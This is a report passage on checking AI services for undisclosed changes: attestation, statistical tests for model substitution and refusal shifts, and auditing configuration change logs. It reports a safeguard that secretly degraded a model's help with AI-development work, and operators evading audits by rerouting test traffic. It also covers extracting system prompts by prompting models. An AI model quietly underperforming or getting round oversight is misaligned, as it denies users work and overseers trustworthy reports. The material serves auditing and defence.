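All of this depends on the chip's signing key being secret, but researchers have extracted and published keys from some AMD processors. According to Hess and colleagues, AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. The WhatsApp app originally accepted any genuine AMD chip, so an insider could have used a published key to sign a false report for a fake server. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which the auditors consider a partial fix.

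Old firmware caused a similar problem. The app relied on the security version that a chip's firmware reported about itself, and compromised firmware could have reported a newer one. The app now compares the reported version with AMD's certificate, which the firmware can't forge.

AMD's technology also isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, such as tampering with the memory chips. This is a particular weakness when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator owns the machines. Trail of Bits recommends protecting the servers with tamper-evident measures and recording who has had custody of each processor. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that both WhatsApp audits similarly concluded that the system's security still depends on assumptions of trust.

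The outsider also has to trust the chip's maker, since anyone with the maker's signing keys could certify a false report. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But then a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the secret model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct, would avoid this dependence on hardware, but Bicakci considers them currently far too slow for large language models.

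### Servers outside the attestation

An attestation describes only the server that produced it. Suppose an operator has 200 servers, attests 190 and runs the other ten with a different threshold. All 190 reports are genuine, and a regulator who examines them will find nothing wrong, because they can't show whether the operator is running other servers.

Clients can solve this by sending data only to servers with a valid attestation, as Apple's devices and the WhatsApp app do. An operator can still run unattested servers, but those clients won't use them. Someone who reaches a chatbot through an ordinary web browser lacks this protection because the browser doesn't check for an attestation.

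If only some clients check, the operator may be able to recognise them and send them to the attested servers. WhatsApp's method would make this harder because it uses a random value already present in every encrypted connection as the challenge, which doesn't reveal whether the client will check the answer. The odds are then the same as in a random check of servers. If clients check a random 1% of connections and the operator diverts 300 connections to an unattested server, there is about a 95% chance that at least one check fails. The checks would probably miss a diversion of only ten connections. A small share of clients could therefore protect the rest against a large diversion, as long as they report failures to someone who will investigate.

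### What large clouds offer

Customers of the best-known AI services mostly can't get such attestations yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to govern deployed AI models. It classes attested inference as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration. Google and AWS rent out trusted execution environments but don't offer attested replies through their own model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI had no documentation for confidential inference. Ansari attributes the gap to companies' product decisions, since the underlying technology is already in production.

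These findings rest on documents from 22 May 2026. The study leaves out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which it considers largely a duplicate of OpenAI's. This omits a relevant case, since Bicakci describes a confidential service on Azure whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. In November, Shiina and colleagues mentioned similar efforts under way at OpenAI and Anthropic.

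Ansari is more pessimistic about hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs, estimating that they need another five to ten years of research. That estimate looks cautious because the prototypes by Schnabl and Jin already attest each reply, though neither is a commercial product. Ansari also finds that none of the 20 mechanisms would be adequate against a state-level operator determined to defeat it.

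## Detecting undisclosed changes from a service's answers

Customers who can't get an attestation can still test a service by sending it a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, with the same options, and looking for differences in the answers that are too large to be chance. This takes statistics, because answers vary even when nobody has changed anything. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several companies' copies of two open-weight models, with random word choice turned off. The outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

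### Comparing two sets of answers

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou benchmarked versions of ChatGPT from different dates. Results varied widely and sometimes got much worse, for example on programming and mathematics, according to Metaxa and Engler's *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026). OpenAI had openly released these as different versions, so the study didn't test for undisclosed changes. Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

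*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, treats the problem as a standard statistical one. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token (a word or word fragment). If the model is the same, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers within one set. To find out how large a difference in similarity chance can produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the difference.

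Cai and colleagues found that this test misses small changes. They mixed answers from a large model with answers from a compressed version, which is cheaper to run. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test did no better than chance. They also trained text classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

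A test described in *DiFR* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but it compares that answer with about 100 from the tester's own copy of the model, so it is unsuitable for models whose weights are secret. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that needs no copy of the model. It compares texts collected from a service at different times, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples have the same distribution. The method detected the effects of subtle prompt injection (instructions that someone slips into a model's input), so it might also detect an edited system prompt.

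### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues use these in a very cheap test. They send the letter "x", request a single token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. If $a_i$ is the average for token $i$ in one period, $b_i$ the average in another, and $n$ the number of tokens, the difference between the periods is

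$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i-b_i|.$$

Shuffling again shows how large $S$ can get by chance. The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models and tested how well three methods could distinguish them from the originals. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
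| Model equality test | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one company) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable. When they asked companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

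Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned token probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that uses only text. It relies on prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. If $d$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two tokens and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of the first is

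$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 0 between two tokens' logits gives each token a 50% chance. If an update widens the gap to 0.2, the first token appears 88% of the time. The same update would be invisible on a prompt where the gap was already 2, because the first token appeared more than 99.99% of the time before the update.

A tester can find prompts that get more than one answer by sending many short prompts three times each. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one such prompt. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The other seven had no confirmed explanation.

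### Testing for a substituted model

A company that resells access to models can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect this by asking for random numbers or strings, since each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. They first collect answers from the advertised model and from likely substitutes. They then count how many of the service's answers would be unusual for the advertised model. If such answers make up a share $\alpha$ of the advertised model's output, $q$ of the substitute's and $f$ of the service's, the share of requests that went to the substitute is about

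$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.02$, $q=0.62$ and $f=0.20$, the estimate is 0.18/0.60, or 30%. In tests on commercial models that were different enough to tell apart, the method detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time and raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases with no substitution. But it flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies that served the same model, because they compressed it differently or used different low-level software.

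*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to avoid false alarms. The test measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look too surprising. On 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size.

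These audits help customers check that they are getting the model they paid for, but they are of limited use for checking a configuration record. *API-TAIL* adjusts for temperature and default system prompts because honest companies set these differently. Zhang and colleagues don't look for changes in reasoning effort because these wouldn't earn a reseller extra profit under token-based billing. A service could therefore pass both audits even if its operator had just rewritten the system prompt.

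### How many prompts a refusal test needs

To monitor a safeguard, a tester can count refusals. Suppose a service refuses 10% of a set of sensitive prompts, and the tester wants to know if this falls to 6%. The test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. It should also work at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of prompts needed in each period is about

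$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
=\frac{7.84\times 0.1464}{0.0016}\approx 717.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 721, so the tester needs about 720 prompts before the suspected change and 720 after it. Detecting a smaller change, such as a fall from 10% to 9%, would take far more prompts, about 13,500 in each period.

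A test repeated every week at the 5% level produces an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the tester could divide the 5% level by 52, but the original example would then need about 1,570 prompts per period.

A small change to a safety threshold may barely affect the overall refusal rate. Suppose an operator raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, which changes the result only for replies that score between the two. If 0.2% of ordinary prompts lead to such replies, the refusal rate might fall from 5% to 4.8%, and a tester would need about 183,000 prompts in each period to detect the drop.

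Prompts whose replies score close to the threshold make a change in it much easier to detect. Outsiders can't see the scores, but they can look for prompts that the service refuses about half the time. A model words its replies differently each time, so such a prompt probably produces scores on both sides of the threshold. If raising the threshold cuts refusals on these prompts from 50% to 20%, fewer than 40 attempts in each period are enough to detect the change. The tester should measure the starting rate again after choosing the prompts, because some will have been near 50% only by luck. An operator might mistake many borderline questions about pathogens for an attack and suspend the account, so it is safer for an outside researcher to ask permission first.

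### Which change, and for whom

Even a clear change in a service's answers doesn't show which setting caused it. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a system that sends chatbots the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 appeared to refuse more often on content related to Israel. A month later, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, and the rate returned to normal a week later. They suggest that company policy may be behind such shifts but acknowledge that their data can't prove it. A new system prompt, classifier or model version could have caused either shift.

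An outside tester cannot tell from a service's answers whether the operator recorded a change. The operator's private repository may contain a signed commit for it even if there was no public announcement. The tester can provide an approximate date for the change, which an auditor with access to the repository can check against the commits.

A service may also treat testers differently from ordinary users. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest company could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Testers can make this harder by varying the wording and using ordinary accounts. Feature flags can also hide a change from testers, without any intent to deceive. If a flag applies a weaker filter to 1% of users, a single test account has a 1% chance of being among them, no matter how many prompts it sends. Testers would need about 300 accounts for a 95%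 chance of finding the weaker filter. Many chatbots also remember facts about their users, so a new account may get different answers than an account with years of history.

### Websites and developer interfaces

A dispute over a test of election answers shows why the choice of interface matters. In November 2026, NPR published McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), which included a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that about a third of Claude's answers about voting were incorrect or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards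 may not have been active. The nonprofit said an internal check had found the API and web answers comparable.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. It runs its deployed models with extra monitoring and a system prompt to reduce election-related abuse, and the prompts it publishes apply only to its website and mobile apps. But the nonprofit's comparison is more direct evidence about these questions, even if outsiders can't check it. Repeating the test on the website now wouldn't show who was right, because Anthropic has since changed Claude's instructions there for requests for voting advice. Testers should therefore use the same interface as the people they are concerned about, and save the date and account type with every answer.

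### Published and extracted prompts

If a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can check them for edits instead of inferring edits from the service's answers. In its 2025 comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and xAI published them for their leading models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for AI developers are asked to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

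A published prompt may be incomplete, as the sentence missing from Grok's public prompts showed. Outsiders can check by getting the model to repeat its instructions. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares Anthropic's published text with a copy that someone had extracted this way. The extracted copy began with the same material but continued with descriptions of Claude's tools. Anthropic had left these descriptions out of the published prompt, so it could have rewritten them without changing that prompt. The instructions for web search alone came to 6,471 tokens and covered when to search, how many searches to run and how much text to quote.

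Almost a year later, when writing *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison still had to ask Claude for its tool descriptions, and got a list of 23 tools. Extracted text is weaker evidence than a file from the operator, because a model can leave out or invent instructions. A tester can extract the prompt in several new sessions and keep only the passages that are the same each time. If the operator publishes part of the prompt, comparing that part with the extracted version gives some idea of how accurate the rest of the extracted text is.

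### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released a safeguard meant to be invisible to users. When a request to Claude Fable 5 concerned developing advanced language models, such as building systems to train them, the service still answered but made Claude less effective. Anthropic described the safeguard in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, but did not notify users when it was active. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

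Random testing would have been very unlikely to reveal this change, since 10,000 ordinary prompts would include only about three affected ones. Counting refusals wouldn't have worked either, because the model didn't refuse. A tester would have had to suspect the topic, send many technical questions about it and compare the quality of the answers with that of answers on similar topics.

After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas it could release an invisible one quickly and target it more narrowly. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic said it would now send flagged requests to the older model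 Opus 4.8, notify the user each time, and give API customers a reason for the refusal. A tester can therefore send the same technical questions every week and count how many trigger the safeguard, without judging the quality of the answers.

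## Auditing whether a change log is complete

Unlike an outside tester, an auditor with access to the operator's systems can look for unrecorded changes. The auditor lists the changes that took effect in production and searches for a commit for each one.

Financial auditors have long had to look for transactions missing from a company's books, and many of their rules carry over to change logs. This section uses rules from the PCAOB, the US board that sets standards for audits of public companies. These rules don't bind anyone who audits an AI service's configuration.

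### Why the sample can't come from the repository

Suppose engineers made 240 changes to a service's live settings in a quarter and had committed 231 of them by the time they took effect. An auditor who samples those 231 commits and looks for each one in production will find them all, however large the sample, but will miss the other nine changes because they had no commits to sample.

According to the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones and has to select from a source that includes the omissions. For example, an auditor looking for sales missing from the books can start with shipping documents, because goods leave the warehouse whether or not anyone records the sale. For configuration, the equivalent sources are the change histories of consoles, flag platforms and deployment systems, and the fingerprints that servers log.

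### The procedure

The audit has five steps:

1. Fix the services, settings, kinds of traffic and dates that the audit covers.
2. List every system that can write those settings.
3. Get each system's own list of changes to production in that period.
4. Look for a commit that matches each change, or each change in a random sample.
5. Check that each commit in the period took effect in production.

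The audit's scope should specify kinds of traffic as well as services, since an audit of "the public chatbot" could leave out contractors or internal testers. The auditor also needs the live configuration at the start and end of the period. Applying every recorded change to the opening configuration should produce the closing one. If the threshold was 0.80 at the start and the only commits changed it to 0.70 and then to 0.75, a live value of 0.85 at the end must come from something other than those commits. This test takes little work, but it misses any change that someone reversed before the period ended.

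For step 2, the auditor can start from the operator's inventory but has to test it. Invoices may reveal a feature-flag platform that nobody mentioned, and the source code shows which outside services the program contacts. Asking staff is useful, but under the PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, their answers are not enough by themselves.

Step 4 needs a strict definition of a match. A commit should match a live change only if it has the same setting, value and kind of traffic, and predates the change taking effect. Each commit should also match only one change, apart from the stages of its own rollout. Suppose a January commit in the repository sets a threshold to 0.80. In March, an engineer raises the live value to 0.95 in a console and restores it an hour later. A program that compares only values would match the return to 0.80 with the January commit, although neither March change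 is on record.

### Testing the operator's lists

The lists in step 3 usually come from the operator, who has an interest in the result. When auditors use information that a company produced, the PCAOB requires them to "test the accuracy and completeness of the information" or to test the company's controls over both. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists this testing among the common areas of deficiency that its staff raised with audit firms in 2021 and 2022.

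The simplest way for an auditor to test a change list is to get it directly from the system with a read-only account, since evidence an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable. If an engineer has to run the query, the auditor should watch and keep its exact text, because a filter for the production environment, for example, might drop edits to a shared setting that production inherits.

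The auditor can also ask an engineer to make a harmless change through each path, such as an edit to an unused field, and then check whether it appears in the change log. If the change is missing, other changes made through that path are probably missing too. If it appears, the path was being logged that day, but this is weaker evidence about the preceding months. Staff may also follow a procedure more carefully when an auditor is watching.

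Auditors also need to test a spreadsheet exported from a feature-flag vendor, because the operator could have edited it before giving it to them. For audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out how a company received and processed electronic information from external sources. They must also test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls that would prevent it from doing so.

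Comparing two lists made in different ways gives an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the systems' histories contain $n_1=480$ changes, the servers' fingerprints reveal $n_2=100$, and $m=96$ changes are on both lists. The histories therefore include 96% of the changes that the fingerprints revealed. If they include the same share of all changes, the total is about

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{480\times 100}{96}=500.$$

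The two lists together have 484 different changes, so about 16 are on neither. This assumes that a change's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. But some changes, such as a brief edit on a single server, are hard to find by any method, so the true total is probably higher.

### Nine changes without a matching commit

In the example of 240 changes, suppose the auditor has tested the lists and uses a program to trace every change. It finds 231 matches. The auditor then investigates the other nine by hand:

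| Type of change | Number | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency overrides recorded late | 4 | Each has an incident number and a commit made 2 to 31 hours afterwards |
| Automated changes | 3 | A rollout rule on the flag platform restored an old prompt when errors rose |
| Unexplained changes | 2 | Someone used a shared administrator account, with no incident or ticket |

The PCAOB asks auditors to consider the nature and cause of exceptions as well as their number. The four overrides share a cause, which the operator could remove with the kind of override tool described earlier.

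The auditor should count the three automated changes as missing, unless the operator's written policy had already excluded them before the audit began. The repository contains the rollout rule but not the error rates that triggered it, so a reader can't tell when each change happened or which prompt was in force on a given afternoon. If the record also included those error rates, the operator would have a good argument that the changes were on record.

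The two unexplained changes need a wider search. Suppose one of them raised the threshold for dangerous biology from 0.80 to 0.95 for 47 minutes. The auditor should look at everything else the shared account did during the quarter. The operator should search the request logs for replies from those 47 minutes that scored between 0.80 and 0.95, because users received them.

The unmatched changes make up 3.75% of the total, and the unexplained ones less than 1%. Those percentages are a poor guide to risk, because the one change associated with the 47 minutes may matter more than the other 239 combined.

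Step 5 starts from the repository. Suppose it has 239 commits for the quarter, of which 235 correspond to production changes, including the four late ones. Engineers replaced three of the remaining four before deploying them. The fourth would have tightened a filter, but its deployment failed and nobody noticed. Tracing from production to the repository could not have revealed this, because there was no change in production to trace.

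### What a sample can support

Financial auditors may test every item when they can automate the test effectively. Change log auditors can do the same for most settings, because a program can match them to commits. Sampling makes sense when each comparison takes human judgement, such as deciding whether a reworded prompt is the one that reviewers approved.

Checking only a sample of the changes would have been unreliable in the example. An auditor who checked a random 60 of the 240 changes would have had a 7% chance of missing all nine exceptions and a 56% chance of missing both unexplained ones.

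For a busier service with 12,000 changes a year, suppose the auditor checks 60 at random and all of them match. If a share $p$ of all the changes has no matching commit, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest rate consistent with it at 95% confidence is the one for which that probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049.$$

Up to about 4.9% of the changes, or more than 580, could still lack a matching commit. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would require sampling 2,995 changes and finding a matching commit for every one.

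This agrees with a PCAOB example, in which an auditor who can tolerate a 5% exception rate can accept a sample of 60 with no exceptions. Two or more exceptions may be too many. The example doesn't cover a single exception, which would raise the upper limit on that rate to about 7.7%.

A 5% rate is more tolerable in financial auditing, where a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper. In a configuration audit, an unrecorded change to a safety threshold is itself the failure the auditor is looking for. The auditor should therefore trace every change to thresholds, classifiers and traffic rules, and sample only the rest. The auditor can't project results for hand-picked items onto the others, so the two groups need separate conclusions.

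The sample should cover the whole period, and every change should have a chance of selection. If the auditor can't check a selected change, perhaps because a prompt tool has deleted the old text, the change should normally count as an exception. Replacing it with one that is easier to check would make the log look better than it is. The 4.9% limit applies only to changes on the lists, so if the operator left a whole console off them, a sample with no exceptions is no evidence about the edits made there.

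### What current rules require

NIST SP 800-53 catalogues security controls for US federal systems, and many companies also use it. Its configuration-management controls include keeping a documented baseline configuration, retaining records of controlled changes and monitoring changes to settings. For high-impact systems, it adds a control to "manage, apply, and verify configuration settings" with automated tools. This nearly requires organisations to compare the record with the live system, but they decide which components the control covers.

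Many technology companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The change-management criterion requires the company to authorise, document, test, approve and implement its changes. Linford & Co, an audit firm, explains that the choice of sampling method can depend on how the list of items was generated. A customer reading the results should also ask how the list was generated. If it came from a ticketing system, a report with no exceptions gives no evidence about changes made without a ticket.

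The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). These include events that help identify a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Providers must also keep their technical documentation up to date (European Commission, *Article 11*), include in it "a description of relevant changes made by the provider" (European Commission, *Annex IV*), and have "procedures for the management of modifications" (European Commission, *Article 17*). A provider could write all of this from its repository without reading any live settings.

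These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider's change log could therefore become evidence of whether the rules apply to its system.

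Rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can choose to demonstrate compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers models that pose systemic risks, explains that companies need to keep records before an incident because the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of one.

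The Model Report that signatories give the EU's AI Office covers the system prompt, the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires the company to keep a detailed, current description of the safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release. The report must have a changelog, but it records edits to the report, not changes to the live service. A company must update the report if its case that the risks are acceptable has been "materially undermined". If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before the change reaches the market. A small adjustment to a threshold might never require an update.

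None of these provisions expressly requires an operator to prove that its running configuration matches its record. However, for certain AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, the European Union lets the AI Office order access, appoint independent auditors and require companies to retain data. It can also fine a company for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. A company that handed over a change log with omissions might therefore be fined even if no rule required it to keep the log.

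### Wording the conclusion

The auditor's conclusion should be no stronger than the tests behind it:

| Evidence | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The auditor examined only the repository | "The history matches the checkpoint of 1 July. The audit did not test whether production changes are missing." |
| A random sample of 60 changes from untested lists, with no exceptions | "All 60 changes have a matching commit. At 95% confidence, at most 4.9% of the listed changes lack one. The audit did not test whether the lists are complete." |
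| Every change on tested lists, with exceptions | "The log was not complete for the quarter. Nine of 240 changes had no commit when they took effect, and five still have none." |
| Every change on tested lists and the fingerprints from every server, with no exceptions | "The audit found no unrecorded changes. It could have missed a change that left no log entry and ended between two fingerprints." |
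| The same tests, plus an attested loader that logs each setting before using it | "Every configuration that the loader applied is in the log. This assumes sound hardware and no way round the loader." |
| One system's log was off for a week | "The auditor could not reach a conclusion for changes made through the console from 3 to 9 September." |

Readers should be suspicious of a report that calls the log complete without naming the systems that supplied the lists and explaining how the auditor tested them. If the report describes only interviews and a sample of tickets, the auditor probably never looked for changes made outside the normal process.

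Gaps in logging are another warning sign. The auditor should find out who can switch off each log, whether anyone did, and whether entries expire before the audit. An empty log may mean only that nothing was recording, as with Anthropic's contractor traffic.

Shared administrator accounts weaken the audit even when every log is intact. The auditor can see that a threshold changed but not who changed it, so they can't tell whether the person who approved the late commit also made the edit. The audit is also weaker if the engineers who change settings can delete log entries or prepare the lists for the auditor.

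Unlisted traffic is harder to notice, but an auditor can find it by counting requests. If the model servers handled 52 million requests in a day and the traffic sources in the audit's scope account for 50 million, the other 2 million may have run under settings nobody examined. The auditor should find out where those requests came from before drawing conclusions about the whole service.
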